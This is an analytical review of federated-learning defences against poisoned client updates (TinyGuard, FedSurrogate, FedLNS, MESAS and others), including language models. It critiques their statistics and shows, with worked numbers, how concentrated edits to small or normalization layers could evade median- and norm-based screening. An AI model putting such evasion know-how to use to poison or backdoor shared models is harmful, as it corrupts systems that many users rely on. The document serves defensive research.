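### What the layer selection contributes

The paper's appendix compares versions of FedSurrogate with different components, but none runs the same pipeline on the whole model. The comparison covers one attack on CIFAR-10 and measures accuracy. Each component improved accuracy, and the rescue step added the most, at 1.56 points. In a second test of how the server picks donors, cosine distance gave 87.9% accuracy and Euclidean distance 85.9%, with almost the same attack success. That difference is surprisingly large for updates with a weight of only 0.3, and the paper doesn't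 report how much results vary between runs.

Without a whole-model version of FedSurrogate for comparison, we can't credit its improvement over FLAME to layer selection alone. FedSurrogate also adds the second score, the rescue and the repair, and it leaves out the noise that FLAME adds to the average.

The test of the rescue cutoff gives a rough idea of how much each part contributes. With the cutoff at 0.1, the server rescued few suspects and FedSurrogate's false-positive rate was 24.7%, compared with 31.9% for FLAME. With the cutoff at 0.4, FedSurrogate's rate was 3.7%. Most of the reduction in false positives therefore seems to come from the rescue, which uses the fixed layers rather than the ones where clients disagree most.

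## TinyGuard: relative norms in a fingerprint of each update

FedSurrogate selects layers by the direction of clients' updates and ignores their length at that stage. TinyGuard (February 2026), by contrast, reduces each update to a "fingerprint", a short list of statistics, most of which describe size. It then removes clients whose fingerprints are far from the typical one.

### What the fingerprint contains

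| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Whole-model norms | The overall size of the update |
| Relative norms, ‖u_i,l‖ / ‖u_i‖, one per layer | How that size is divided among the layers |
| Moments | The distribution of the entries, for example whether it is lopsided |
| Sparsity | How many entries are at or near zero |
| Top-k concentration | How much of the update lies in its k largest entries |

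The whole-model norms include the sum of absolute values, Σ |u_i,j|, as well as the Euclidean length ‖u_i‖.

If φ_i is client i's fingerprint and m is the list of medians over clients, the client's score is the distance between them:

d_i = ‖φ_i − m‖

A parameter λ, 2.5 by default, controls how large a distance the server tolerates. Under the median-and-MAD rule common in this field, the server would remove client i if

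d_i > median(d) + λ · MAD(d)

It then averages the remaining updates as usual.

TinyGuard's main selling point is speed. It computes the fingerprints in one pass over each update, whereas Krum compares every pair of clients, or 1,225 pairs for 50 clients. TinyGuard has a smaller advantage over the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. TinyGuard's designers consider the trimmed mean's sorting prohibitive for large models, but for a fixed number of clients, the work of both methods grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

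### What the relative norm adds

Multiplying a layer's update by c changes its relative norm from r to

r′ = cr / √(1 + r²(c² − 1))

When r is small, r′ is close to cr, so the relative norm of a small layer grows almost as fast as the layer's own norm. The table applies this to the layers with 1,000,000 and 100 parameters.

| Change to the update | Whole-model norm | Small layer's relative norm | Large layer's relative norm |
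|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0005 | 0.0100 | 0.99995 |
| Small layer multiplied by 10 | 10.05 | 0.0995 | 0.995 |
| Both layers multiplied by 10 | 100.005 | 0.0100 | 0.99995 |
| Small layer reversed | 10.0005 | 0.0100 | 0.99995 |

The tenfold edit to the small layer raises the whole-model norm by 0.5% and the layer's relative norm by almost 900%. Scaling the entire update changes the whole-model norm but not the relative norms, so both statistics are worth including.

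Relative norms are also less likely than plain layer update norms to make an honest client look suspicious for sending a large update. A client with a lot of data may send an update with a larger norm in every layer, but if all the norms grow by about the same factor, the relative norms stay about the same.

Reversing the signs of a layer's entries changes none of these norms. It might change the moments, since a lopsided distribution becomes lopsided the other way, but the moments are computed over all the entries together, so reversing 100 out of a million hardly affects them.

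### Statistics on different scales

TinyGuard's scoring rule, as printed, adds up squared differences between statistics of very different sizes without first putting them on a common scale, so it can lose the signal from the relative norm.

If the entries in the example follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, the sum of their absolute values is about 8,000. Suppose honest clients differ by 5% in this sum, or about 400. An honest client whose sum is 400 above the median has a squared distance of at least 400², or 160,000. The next table shows what the tenfold edit contributes if the attacker's update is otherwise typical.

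| Statistic | Typical honest value | Honest standard deviation | Change caused by the edit | Squared change | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 8,000 | 400 | 7.2 | 52 | 0.02 |
| Whole-model norm | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Small layer's relative norm | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 90 |

The statistic that changes by 90 standard deviations adds 0.008 to the squared distance. The attacker's total is about 52, so the server would rank the attacker among the most ordinary clients in the round.

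The description of the experiments doesn't mention a scaling step either, but one result suggests the software may include one. In a test with an attacker who knew the defence, TinyGuard describes a mean squared difference of 0.0001 between a malicious and an honest fingerprint as detectable. On the original scales, ordinary variation in the sum of absolute values would be much larger than that, so the difference is detectable only if the software rescales the statistics.

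### Repairing the score

The simplest repair is to divide each statistic's distance from its median by its own spread. For statistic k, the scaled value is

z_i,k = (φ_i,k − m_k) / (1.4826 · MAD_k)

and the score becomes the length of the list of z-values. For normally distributed statistics, this gives roughly the last column of the table, and the edit stands out immediately. *Defending the Edge* uses a similar method, dividing by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, before it combines its scores.

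Scaling creates a new problem when a statistic barely varies. The large layer's relative norm is 0.99995 for a typical client, with a standard deviation of about 0.00001 if the small layer varies as in the table. The tenfold edit lowers this norm by nearly 500 standard deviations, to 0.995, so the layer that the attacker left alone gets the largest score. A minimum value for the MAD would limit this effect.

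Adding many scaled statistics together also hides moderate edits. Suppose a fingerprint has 70 independent statistics. The sum of their squared z-values averages 70 for honest clients, with a standard deviation of about 12. A deviation of 9 in one statistic raises the expected sum to 150, which is easy to see, but a deviation of 4 raises it only to 85, well within the range for honest clients. Testing each statistic separately with a threshold of 3.8 would usually catch the deviation of 4, at a total false-alarm rate of about 1%.

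The statistics aren't independent either. A client with a long update has both a large Euclidean norm and a large sum of absolute values, so the score counts the same difference twice. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, call different scales the "first obstacle" to combining metrics and address correlation at the same time. For each client, they compute three whole-model measures (Euclidean length, the sum of absolute values and a cosine) and add up how far each one is from the other clients' values. With x_i for the resulting list of three sums, the score is

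δ_i = √(x_iᵀ Σ⁻¹ x_i)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the lists. This is the same kind of scaling that ARIBA applies to kernels. It needs more clients than statistics, which is easy with three statistics but not with one for each of ResNet-18's 62 parameter blocks and only 50 clients.

Scale also affects one of Huang and colleagues' arguments for using the sum of absolute values. They prove that, as the number of parameters d grows, the gap between the nearest and farthest points grows faster by a factor of √d for this measure than for Euclidean distance. But its typical value grows faster by the same factor, so the gap relative to the typical value shrinks equally fast for both measures. The proof therefore doesn't show that the sum of absolute values separates clients better.

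Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, avoid the scaling problem by never adding the metrics together. Their defence, MESAS, computes six metrics for the whole model and again for every layer:

- Euclidean distance from the global model
- cosine with the global model
- the number of parameters that increased
- the variance of the parameters
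- the largest change to any parameter
- the smallest nonzero change to any parameter

For each metric, the server tests whether the clients' values are spread evenly on both sides of the median. If they aren't, it splits the clients into two groups by that metric and marks the smaller group as malicious. It removes the marked clients and repeats the process until no test finds an uneven spread.

ResNet-18's 62 blocks and the whole model together give 378 sets of values per pass. With so many chances of a false alarm, the tests have to be strict, so a concentrated edit by one client has to be extreme to trigger them.

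### Accuracy in the experiments

The TinyGuard paper reports tests with 50 clients and non-IID data from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The models were a small convolutional network and two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence. ViT-Lite was trained from scratch, and ViT-Small, with 22 million parameters, used LoRA adapters.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's existing weight matrices and trains a small correction to some of them. The correction to a matrix W is the product of two thin matrices:

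W_new = W + BA

If W is 384 by 384, it has 147,456 entries. With a rank of 8, B is 384 by 8 and A is 8 by 384, so together they have 6,144 entries. In the ViT-Small tests, clients trained and sent 220,000 parameters, 1% of the model.

LoRA makes the dilution problem milder. Thirty-six such pairs would have 221,184 parameters, close to the reported total, and each of the 72 thin matrices would hold 1.4% of them. If all parameters moved equally, multiplying one matrix's update by 10 would raise the whole-model norm by 54%. The LoRA result is therefore weak evidence about models that have both tiny and huge layers.

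The table gives accuracy in percent when 20% of clients are malicious, averaged over four attacks: random noise, reversed signs, updates multiplied by five and flipped labels. The averages are calculated from the individual results because some published averages, such as Krum's 49.5% on Fashion-MNIST, don't match those results.

| Model and dataset | TinyGuard | Trimmed mean | Krum | FoolsGold |
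|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 96.7 | 95.9 | 75.9 | 86.1 |
| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 78.9 | 78.3 | 44.6 | 75.2 |
| ViT-Lite, MNIST | 75.0 | 77.1 | 73.4 | 61.5 |
| ViT-Lite, Fashion-MNIST | 73.7 | 74.5 | 72.8 | 61.2 |
| ViT-Small with LoRA, Fashion-MNIST | 69.9 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 54.7 |

The headline accuracy of "up to 95 percent" is for MNIST, where TinyGuard reached 95.3% against the reversed-sign attack and higher accuracy against the other attacks. It did slightly better than the trimmed mean with the convolutional network and slightly worse with both transformers.

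Differences this small may be due to chance, and the tables don't report the spread between runs. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), which tested backdoor defences for network-intrusion detection, found a large and statistically significant advantage in three runs, but it disappeared when the test used six.

The choice of tests also makes the defence look stronger than it may be. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers and found that about 30% relied on MNIST, which it calls intrinsically robust because the task is so simple. About 40% used simple attacks such as random noise, reversed signs and flipped labels, which earlier work had found to be weak. Three of the four attacks used to test TinyGuard are of this kind.

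Reversing signs is a particularly weak test at this scale. If a fifth of the clients reverse otherwise typical updates, the average still points in the same direction as the honest updates, at 60% of its normal length. In LASA's tests, plain averaging reached 96.9% on MNIST with a quarter of the clients reversing their updates. The set-ups differ, but TinyGuard could have reached its 95.3% without detecting any attackers. Its accuracy tables omit plain averaging under attack.

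### A precision of 0.80

TinyGuard also reports a detection precision of about 0.80 against reversed signs on MNIST. Precision normally means the share of flagged clients that are malicious. If 10 of 50 clients were attackers and the server flagged all 10, this precision would mean that it also flagged two or three of the 40 honest clients. But the paper doesn't report the true-positive rate, so the server might have flagged only four attackers and one honest client.

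TinyGuard's precision stayed between 0.798 and 0.811 as the number of clients, the unevenness of the data and λ varied. The paper takes this as a sign that the method needs little tuning. But it would be odd if raising λ from 2.5 to 10 had almost no effect on which clients the server flags.

In these tests, 80% of the clients were honest, so a detector that never flagged anyone would classify 80% of clients correctly, and 80% of the clients it kept would be honest. If "precision" means either of these percentages, the result shows almost no detection. The published figures are not enough to determine which meaning applies, but a true-positive rate would be.

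Accuracy in these tests was also much lower than in the main results. On MNIST, with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious and reversing the signs of their updates, it was 67.8%, compared with 95.3% in the main table. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which might come from a different network or shorter training. With very uneven data (α = 0.1), accuracy fell to 30.6%. The paper attributes this to the data rather than the defence, but reports no attack-free result on the same split to support this.

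### Attackers who know the defence

TinyGuard's most ambitious claim is that an attacker who knows the defence can't both avoid detection and do damage. TinyGuard tests one such attacker, varying how much it prioritises concealment. It measures damage as the cosine between the malicious update and a chosen harmful direction. When concealment had low priority, the cosine was 0.33. At higher priorities, the mean squared difference between the attacker's fingerprint and an honest one fell about tenfold, and the cosine fell to between 0.07 and 0.10.

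The test is worthwhile because Khan and colleagues recommend attacks tailored to the defence, which many papers omit. But it did not measure how often the server removed these updates or how they affected the model's accuracy. A cosine of 0.07 is also well above the random noise to which TinyGuard's designers compare it, since two random directions in a space of 60,000 parameters typically have a cosine of about 0.004.

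The cosine is an especially poor measure of damage for concentrated edits. If the harmful direction lies entirely within one layer, the cosine between the update and that direction can't exceed the layer's relative norm. In the two-layer example, an attacker could fully control the direction of the small layer's update and the cosine would still be only 0.01, which this test would treat as harmless.

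TinyGuard calls it "mathematically impossible" for an attack to be both stealthy and effective. The fingerprint can't support that claim because, like LASA's sign statistic, it doesn't record which parameter in a layer changed, so two updates that change the classifier in different ways can have the same fingerprint. The paper's limitations section leaves backdoor tests and formal guarantees against informed attackers to future work.

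A failed attack shows only that one particular method didn't work. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested nine existing defences and found that attackers who adapted to several metrics at once could circumvent all of them. Fenaux and colleagues later broke 13 defences with tailored attacks. Some of those defences had passed their designers' own tests against informed attackers.

MESAS relies on a similar claim, that an attacker can't satisfy all six of its metrics at once, but its evidence is stronger because the tests measured whether the backdoor worked. With nine malicious clients among 20 on CIFAR-10, attack success without a defence ranged from 43% to 84% across six scenarios. MESAS reduced it to between 1.4% and 2.4%.

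In one scenario, the attackers made their final layer look honest. FoolsGold, which examined only that layer, left attack success at 63.5%. MESAS examined every layer and reduced it to about 2%, but wrongly removed one honest client. These attackers still had to fit a backdoor into the other layers, so the result doesn't show how MESAS would handle a harmful edit to a few biases.

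## FedLNS: the normalization layers of language models

Most of the defences so far were tested on image classifiers, where the last layer is the obvious small layer to check. Language models have small layers throughout the network. FedLNS (August 2026) screens the clients of a federated language model by checking only its normalization layers, which held less than a thousandth of the parameters in the GPT-style model used in its tests.

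### One scale for every hidden value

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer represents each token as a list of hidden values and passes the list through a stack of blocks. Normalization layers in every block keep these values in a stable range. The standard version, LayerNorm, turns each hidden value h_j into

γ_j (h_j − mean) / (standard deviation) + β_j

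where the mean and standard deviation are those of the token's own list. The scale γ_j and the shift β_j are trainable. RMSNorm, which LLaMA-style models use, has only the scale.

Suppose a token's hidden values are 1, 3, 5 and 7. With all scales at 1 and all shifts at 0, LayerNorm turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Doubling the fourth scale doubles the fourth value to 2.68, and also doubles the fourth value of every other token in every text.

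These layers are small because they have one or two parameters per hidden value, whereas a weight matrix has an entry for every pair of input and output values. The GPT-style model in the tests had 12 blocks and 256 hidden values per token. A standard network of that shape has about 22 million parameters, and its 25 normalization layers hold 12,800 of them, or 0.06%. But each scale multiplies a hidden value, so changing it affects every calculation that uses the result. In the second half of a block, raising one scale by 10% has the same effect (apart from the shift) as raising 1,024 weights by 10%.

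If all parameters move equally, multiplying the changes in one normalization layer by ten raises the whole-model norm by about 0.1%. Doing so in all 25 normalization layers raises it by 2.8%. Equal movement is a fairly reasonable assumption because the clients trained with the AdamW optimizer, which tends to give different parameters steps of similar size.

*FedLNS* also cites earlier work that adapts language models by training only their normalization parameters. That work did not address attack detection, but it suggests that these parameters can record a meaningful amount of what a client has learned.

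### From signatures to a decision

FedLNS works in five steps:

1. The server subtracts the global model's normalization parameters from each client's. The differences are the client's signature.
2. It stores the signature in a bank that holds the latest one from every client seen so far, including clients whose updates it later rejects.
3. For each parameter, it computes the median m and the MAD over the bank and converts the client's change s into z = (s − m) / MAD. The MAD can't fall below one millionth.
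4. It fits two descriptions of the current clients' z-values. One treats them as a single bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian) and the other as a mixture of two. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, decides between them.
5. If one cloud is enough, the server keeps every client. Otherwise it keeps the group whose clients deviate less from the bank, and averages their full updates with weights for the number of training examples.

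The deviation score in the last step is the median of |z| over all of a client's normalization parameters. The server compares the two groups by their median scores.

Standardizing each parameter separately avoids the scaling problem in TinyGuard's printed score. The server also needs no labelled attacks, no clean data of its own and no estimate of how many clients are malicious. Clients send nothing beyond their usual updates.

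The bank helps when attackers happen to dominate a round. In the hardest tests, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and the server drew 20 per round. Attackers then make up at least half of the group in nearly one round in four, which breaks the honest-majority assumption behind a median over the round. A bank with signatures from 100 randomly drawn clients has only about a 0.3% chance of being at least half malicious. (The simple bound proved in *FedLNS* is much looser and gives 13.5%.)

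### What the median does to a concentrated edit

A median over parameters summarizes an attack well when it disturbs most of the signature, but is close to the worst choice for an edit to a single layer. One normalization layer in the GPT-style model has 512 parameters, 4% of the signature. If an attacker's z-values are enormous in that layer but ordinary elsewhere, and honest changes follow a normal distribution, the attacker's deviation score rises only from 1.00 to about 1.05, however large the edit is.

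The mixture model does use every parameter, so it could put such attackers in a separate group. But the server uses the deviation scores to choose which group to keep. Suppose four of 20 clients make this edit, and honest clients' scores vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The attackers' group would have the lower median score about a third of the time, and the server would then keep the four attackers and reject the 16 honest clients. FedSurrogate avoids this failure by trusting a group only if it contains more than half of the clients, but FedLNS sets no minimum group size.

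The signature is divided by layer, so the server could compute a median score for each normalization layer and check the largest. An edit that changed most of a layer would stand out, though 25 scores per client would again require stricter thresholds.

Like the final-layer detectors, FedLNS misses edits outside the layers it checks, unless they change how those layers train. The software selects parameters whose names contain "ln" or "layernorm". In the widely used Hugging Face version of LLaMA, the last normalization layer is called "norm", so this rule would skip it. That layer rescales every hidden value just before the model predicts a token, so a server should probably check it.

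### The argument from token preferences

*FedLNS* gives a theoretical reason for using these parameters. A language model scores every token the way a classifier scores classes, so the difference between the scores of tokens u and v is the logarithm of their probability ratio.

Let Δp be the client's change to the normalization parameters and Δq its change to everything else. The average change in the score difference over many prompts is then

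g_p · Δp + g_q · Δq + R

where g_p and g_q are the average gradients of the difference with respect to the two sets of parameters. The remainder R is at most a constant times the squared norm of the whole update. The first term is the normalization layers' direct contribution to the model's preference for u over v.

The formula is correct, but its proof doesn't depend on normalization. Any set of parameters, such as the output biases or a random thousandth of the weights, could replace p and would have its own first-order term. The formula also doesn't show that the normalization term is large. It describes how changes to parameters affect outputs, while detection depends on whether malicious training changes these parameters in a way that honest training doesn't. And because the formula averages over prompts, a backdoor that acts on a few rare prompts would barely affect it.

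A second result, which covers training as a whole, bounds how far the screened average can be from the honest gradient. The bound adds up three errors: the weight of the malicious clients that remain, the difference between the retained honest clients and all honest clients, and the drift from local training. If these errors vanish over time and some further conditions hold, training approaches a point where the honest gradient is zero. *FedLNS* states that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the screening makes these errors small.

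The case for normalization layers therefore rests on experiments. The appendices vary how full the bank is when screening starts and how the server chooses between one group and two, but no test applies the same bank and mixture model to another small set of parameters or to the full update. Some or all of the benefit might therefore come from the bank rather than from the choice of layers.

### Perplexity under random targets

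The tests used three small models trained from scratch. A GPT-style model predicted the next token in Wikipedia articles (WikiText), a BERT-style model filled in hidden tokens in Shakespeare's plays, and a LLaMA-style model predicted the next token in posts from the programming site StackOverflow. Each setting had 200 clients and ran for 200 rounds with three random seeds. In the non-IID version, each client received two continuous stretches of text, so clients differed in topic or style.

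Malicious clients left their input text unchanged but replaced every token that the model was supposed to predict with a random one. The tests measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the model's average error:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A model that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 1,000, so lower is better.

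The table gives perplexity for the GPT-style model on WikiText. The percentages for non-IID data are calculated from the reported averages.

| Defence | IID, no attack | IID, 40% malicious | Rise | Non-IID, no attack | Non-IID, 40% malicious | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1,243 | 1,591 | 28.0% | 1,211 | 1,596 | 31.7% |
| Norm-bounded averaging | 1,809 | 2,684 | 48.3% | 1,916 | 2,811 | 46.7% |
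| Coordinate-wise median | 1,485 | 1,751 | 18.0% | 1,350 | 1,821 | 34.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 1,242 | 1,689 | 36.1% | 1,226 | 1,819 | 48.4% |
| MultiKrum | 1,242 | 1,450 | 16.7% | 1,225 | 1,580 | 29.0% |
| FLAME | 1,324 | 1,524 | 15.2% | 1,360 | 1,638 | 20.5% |
| FedLNS | 1,247 | 1,282 | 2.8% | 1,226 | 1,287 | 4.9% |

These differences are large compared with the variation between seeds. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean even received the true share of malicious clients, which FedLNS doesn't need. The comparison with norm bounding is less convincing, because clipping raised perplexity from 1,243 to 1,809 before any attack. The bound was evidently tight enough to slow learning from honest clients.

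FedLNS's lead was smaller on the other two models. The next table compares FedLNS with the best other method when 40% of clients were malicious.

| Model and data | Best other method | Its perplexity | FedLNS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-style, IID | MultiKrum | 726 | 698 | 3.9% |
| BERT-style, non-IID | Plain averaging | 732 | 658 | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-style, IID | MultiKrum | 229 | 217 | 5.0% |
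| LLaMA-style, non-IID | MultiKrum | 233 | 220 | 5.7% |

The non-IID result for the BERT-style model is uncertain because FedLNS's lead of 74 points is smaller than either method's standard deviation over the three seeds (92 for FedLNS and 83 for plain averaging). On IID data, FLAME had slightly lower perplexity than FedLNS on this model when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious.

Some of the gap between methods on this split is also unrelated to attackers. With no malicious clients, the tested version of MultiKrum keeps all 20 updates and averages them, yet its result of 691 was worse than the 576 from plain averaging. This is probably because plain averaging gives more weight to clients with more examples and MultiKrum doesn't. FedLNS uses the same weights as plain averaging, so it shares that advantage.

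All of these models are weak by current standards. The GPT-style model has a perplexity above 1,200, so it may have learned little beyond how common each token is. It is unclear whether the signal would look the same in a capable model, whose normalization parameters have already settled.

### An attack that suits the signal

Training on random targets is a broad attack because every target a malicious client uses is wrong, so the whole network receives misleading gradients. The tests include no backdoor and no edit confined to a small layer.

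The attack may also suit normalization layers especially well. A model trained on random targets does best by giving every token about the same probability, so all malicious clients push the model the same way. A model can flatten its predictions by shrinking the hidden values that feed its token scores, and the scales in the last normalization layer of a GPT-style model control the size of those values. The experiments don't test this explanation, but the averaged models' predictions did become much flatter. With norm-bounded averaging on IID WikiText, the average entropy of the predictions rose from 6.55 to 9.69 as the malicious share went from zero to 40%. The maximum for this vocabulary, with every token equally likely, is about 10.8. FedLNS kept the entropy at 6.80.

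The threat model excludes attackers who make their normalization changes resemble honest ones. It also excludes those who create extra identities or change their client ID, either of which could distort the bank. *FedLNS* leaves all three to future work. The first exclusion matters most because the server has no information about a client beyond its normalization changes and doesn't limit the size of the updates it keeps.

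### Two groups in almost every round

The option to keep everyone is meant to protect honest clients when there is no attack, but one ablation suggests that the server hardly ever used it. The ablation compared the normal rule with one that always splits the clients into two groups and drops one. On IID data without malicious clients, both rules gave the GPT-style model a perplexity of 1,246.57, with the same standard deviation over three seeds. The BERT- and LLaMA-style results also matched to the last reported digit. If the normal rule had kept everyone in more than a few rounds, the models would have trained on different updates and the figures should have differed. *FedLNS* interprets the match as low sensitivity to the choice of rule.

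A possible explanation is that the mixture model can favour two groups over one even when no client is malicious. With 20 clients, BIC adds a penalty of about 6 points per signature parameter for the second group. But giving one honest client its own group improves the fit by about 11 points per parameter if the z-values are normally distributed, because the group's centre matches that client exactly and its spread drops to the minimum that the software allows.

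Dropping one or two honest clients per round does little harm when data are IID. It may have done more harm on the non-IID Shakespeare data, where FedLNS reached 644 without an attack, compared with 576 for plain averaging. With 10% malicious clients, FedLNS improved to 577, perhaps because the server then had attackers to drop. Chance could explain part of this. True-positive and false-positive rates would settle the matter, but the results include neither.

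The ablation on the bank has a different problem. By default, screening starts once the bank holds 100 clients, after about seven rounds. *FedLNS* reports that waiting for 150 clients improves perplexity over the first ten screened rounds, and concludes that a fuller bank is better. With 40% malicious clients and IID data, the LLaMA-style model's perplexity fell from 2,408 with no waiting to 610. But the drop was similar with no malicious clients, from 2,258 to 617.

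The improvement is just as large without attackers, so a better reference for spotting them can't explain it. The description of the warm-up is also contradictory, since the global model can't both stay unchanged and include contributions from all participating clients. If clients do contribute, the model with the longest warm-up had simply trained for about 13 more rounds, and attackers' updates enter the model unchecked during the warm-up.

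### Detectors trained on examples of attacks

FedLNS looks for outliers, whereas some other defences for federated language models learn from labelled examples. Berns, Akai and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Weight Statistics for Node Classification and Defense*, presented at the APSIPA signal-processing conference, tested this on DistilBERT, a compact language model with six blocks. For each block, the server computes eight statistics of the weights:

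- the minimum and maximum
- the mean and median
- the two quartiles
- the standard deviation
- the number of weights more than one standard deviation from the mean

The resulting 48 features go to a conventional classifier. Ten training runs had only honest clients. In ten others, one client in ten had the wrong sentiment label on 10% of its film reviews. The classifiers distinguished the two kinds of run with 93% to 98% accuracy. Classifiers given only the first weight of each block reached 69% to 82%.

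The 82% accuracy is a reason for caution, because a few arbitrary weights out of tens of millions shouldn't reveal a mildly mislabelled client that reliably. With only 20 runs, the classifiers may have learned to recognize individual runs, which would be easy if data from one run appeared in both the training and the test set. Berns and colleagues don't describe keeping runs separate. They also label everything from a run with a faulty client as abnormal, including the nine honest clients' weights, so the detector can signal a fault but can't identify the client responsible.

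Berns and colleagues use "layer" to mean a whole transformer block, which has about 7 million parameters in DistilBERT. Only 3,072 of these belong to normalization layers, so an edit there would leave the block's mean, median and quartiles almost unchanged, though it might affect the minimum or maximum. The most important features came from several different blocks, which gives some support for checking more than the last block. They leave non-IID data, other attacks and larger shares of malicious clients to future work.

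*Safe-FedLLM* (2026), presented at the ACL computational-linguistics conference, works at a more realistic scale, with clients that train LoRA adapters to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. According to *FedLNS*, the server extracts features from the adapter updates and passes them to a detector trained beforehand on labelled benign and malicious examples. With 30% malicious clients, the best of three versions scored 52.7% higher than MultiKrum on one measure of safe behaviour. This relative gain on a selected measure doesn't show how many attackers the detector caught. All three versions also improved safety on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the defence added 3.2% to training time.

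A trained detector can find patterns that simple distance measures would miss, but it needs training examples that resemble the attacks it will face. FedLNS needs no such examples, but it works only if clients train the normalization layers. LoRA fine-tuning normally leaves those layers frozen, in which case every client's signature would be zero and the server would have nothing to compare.
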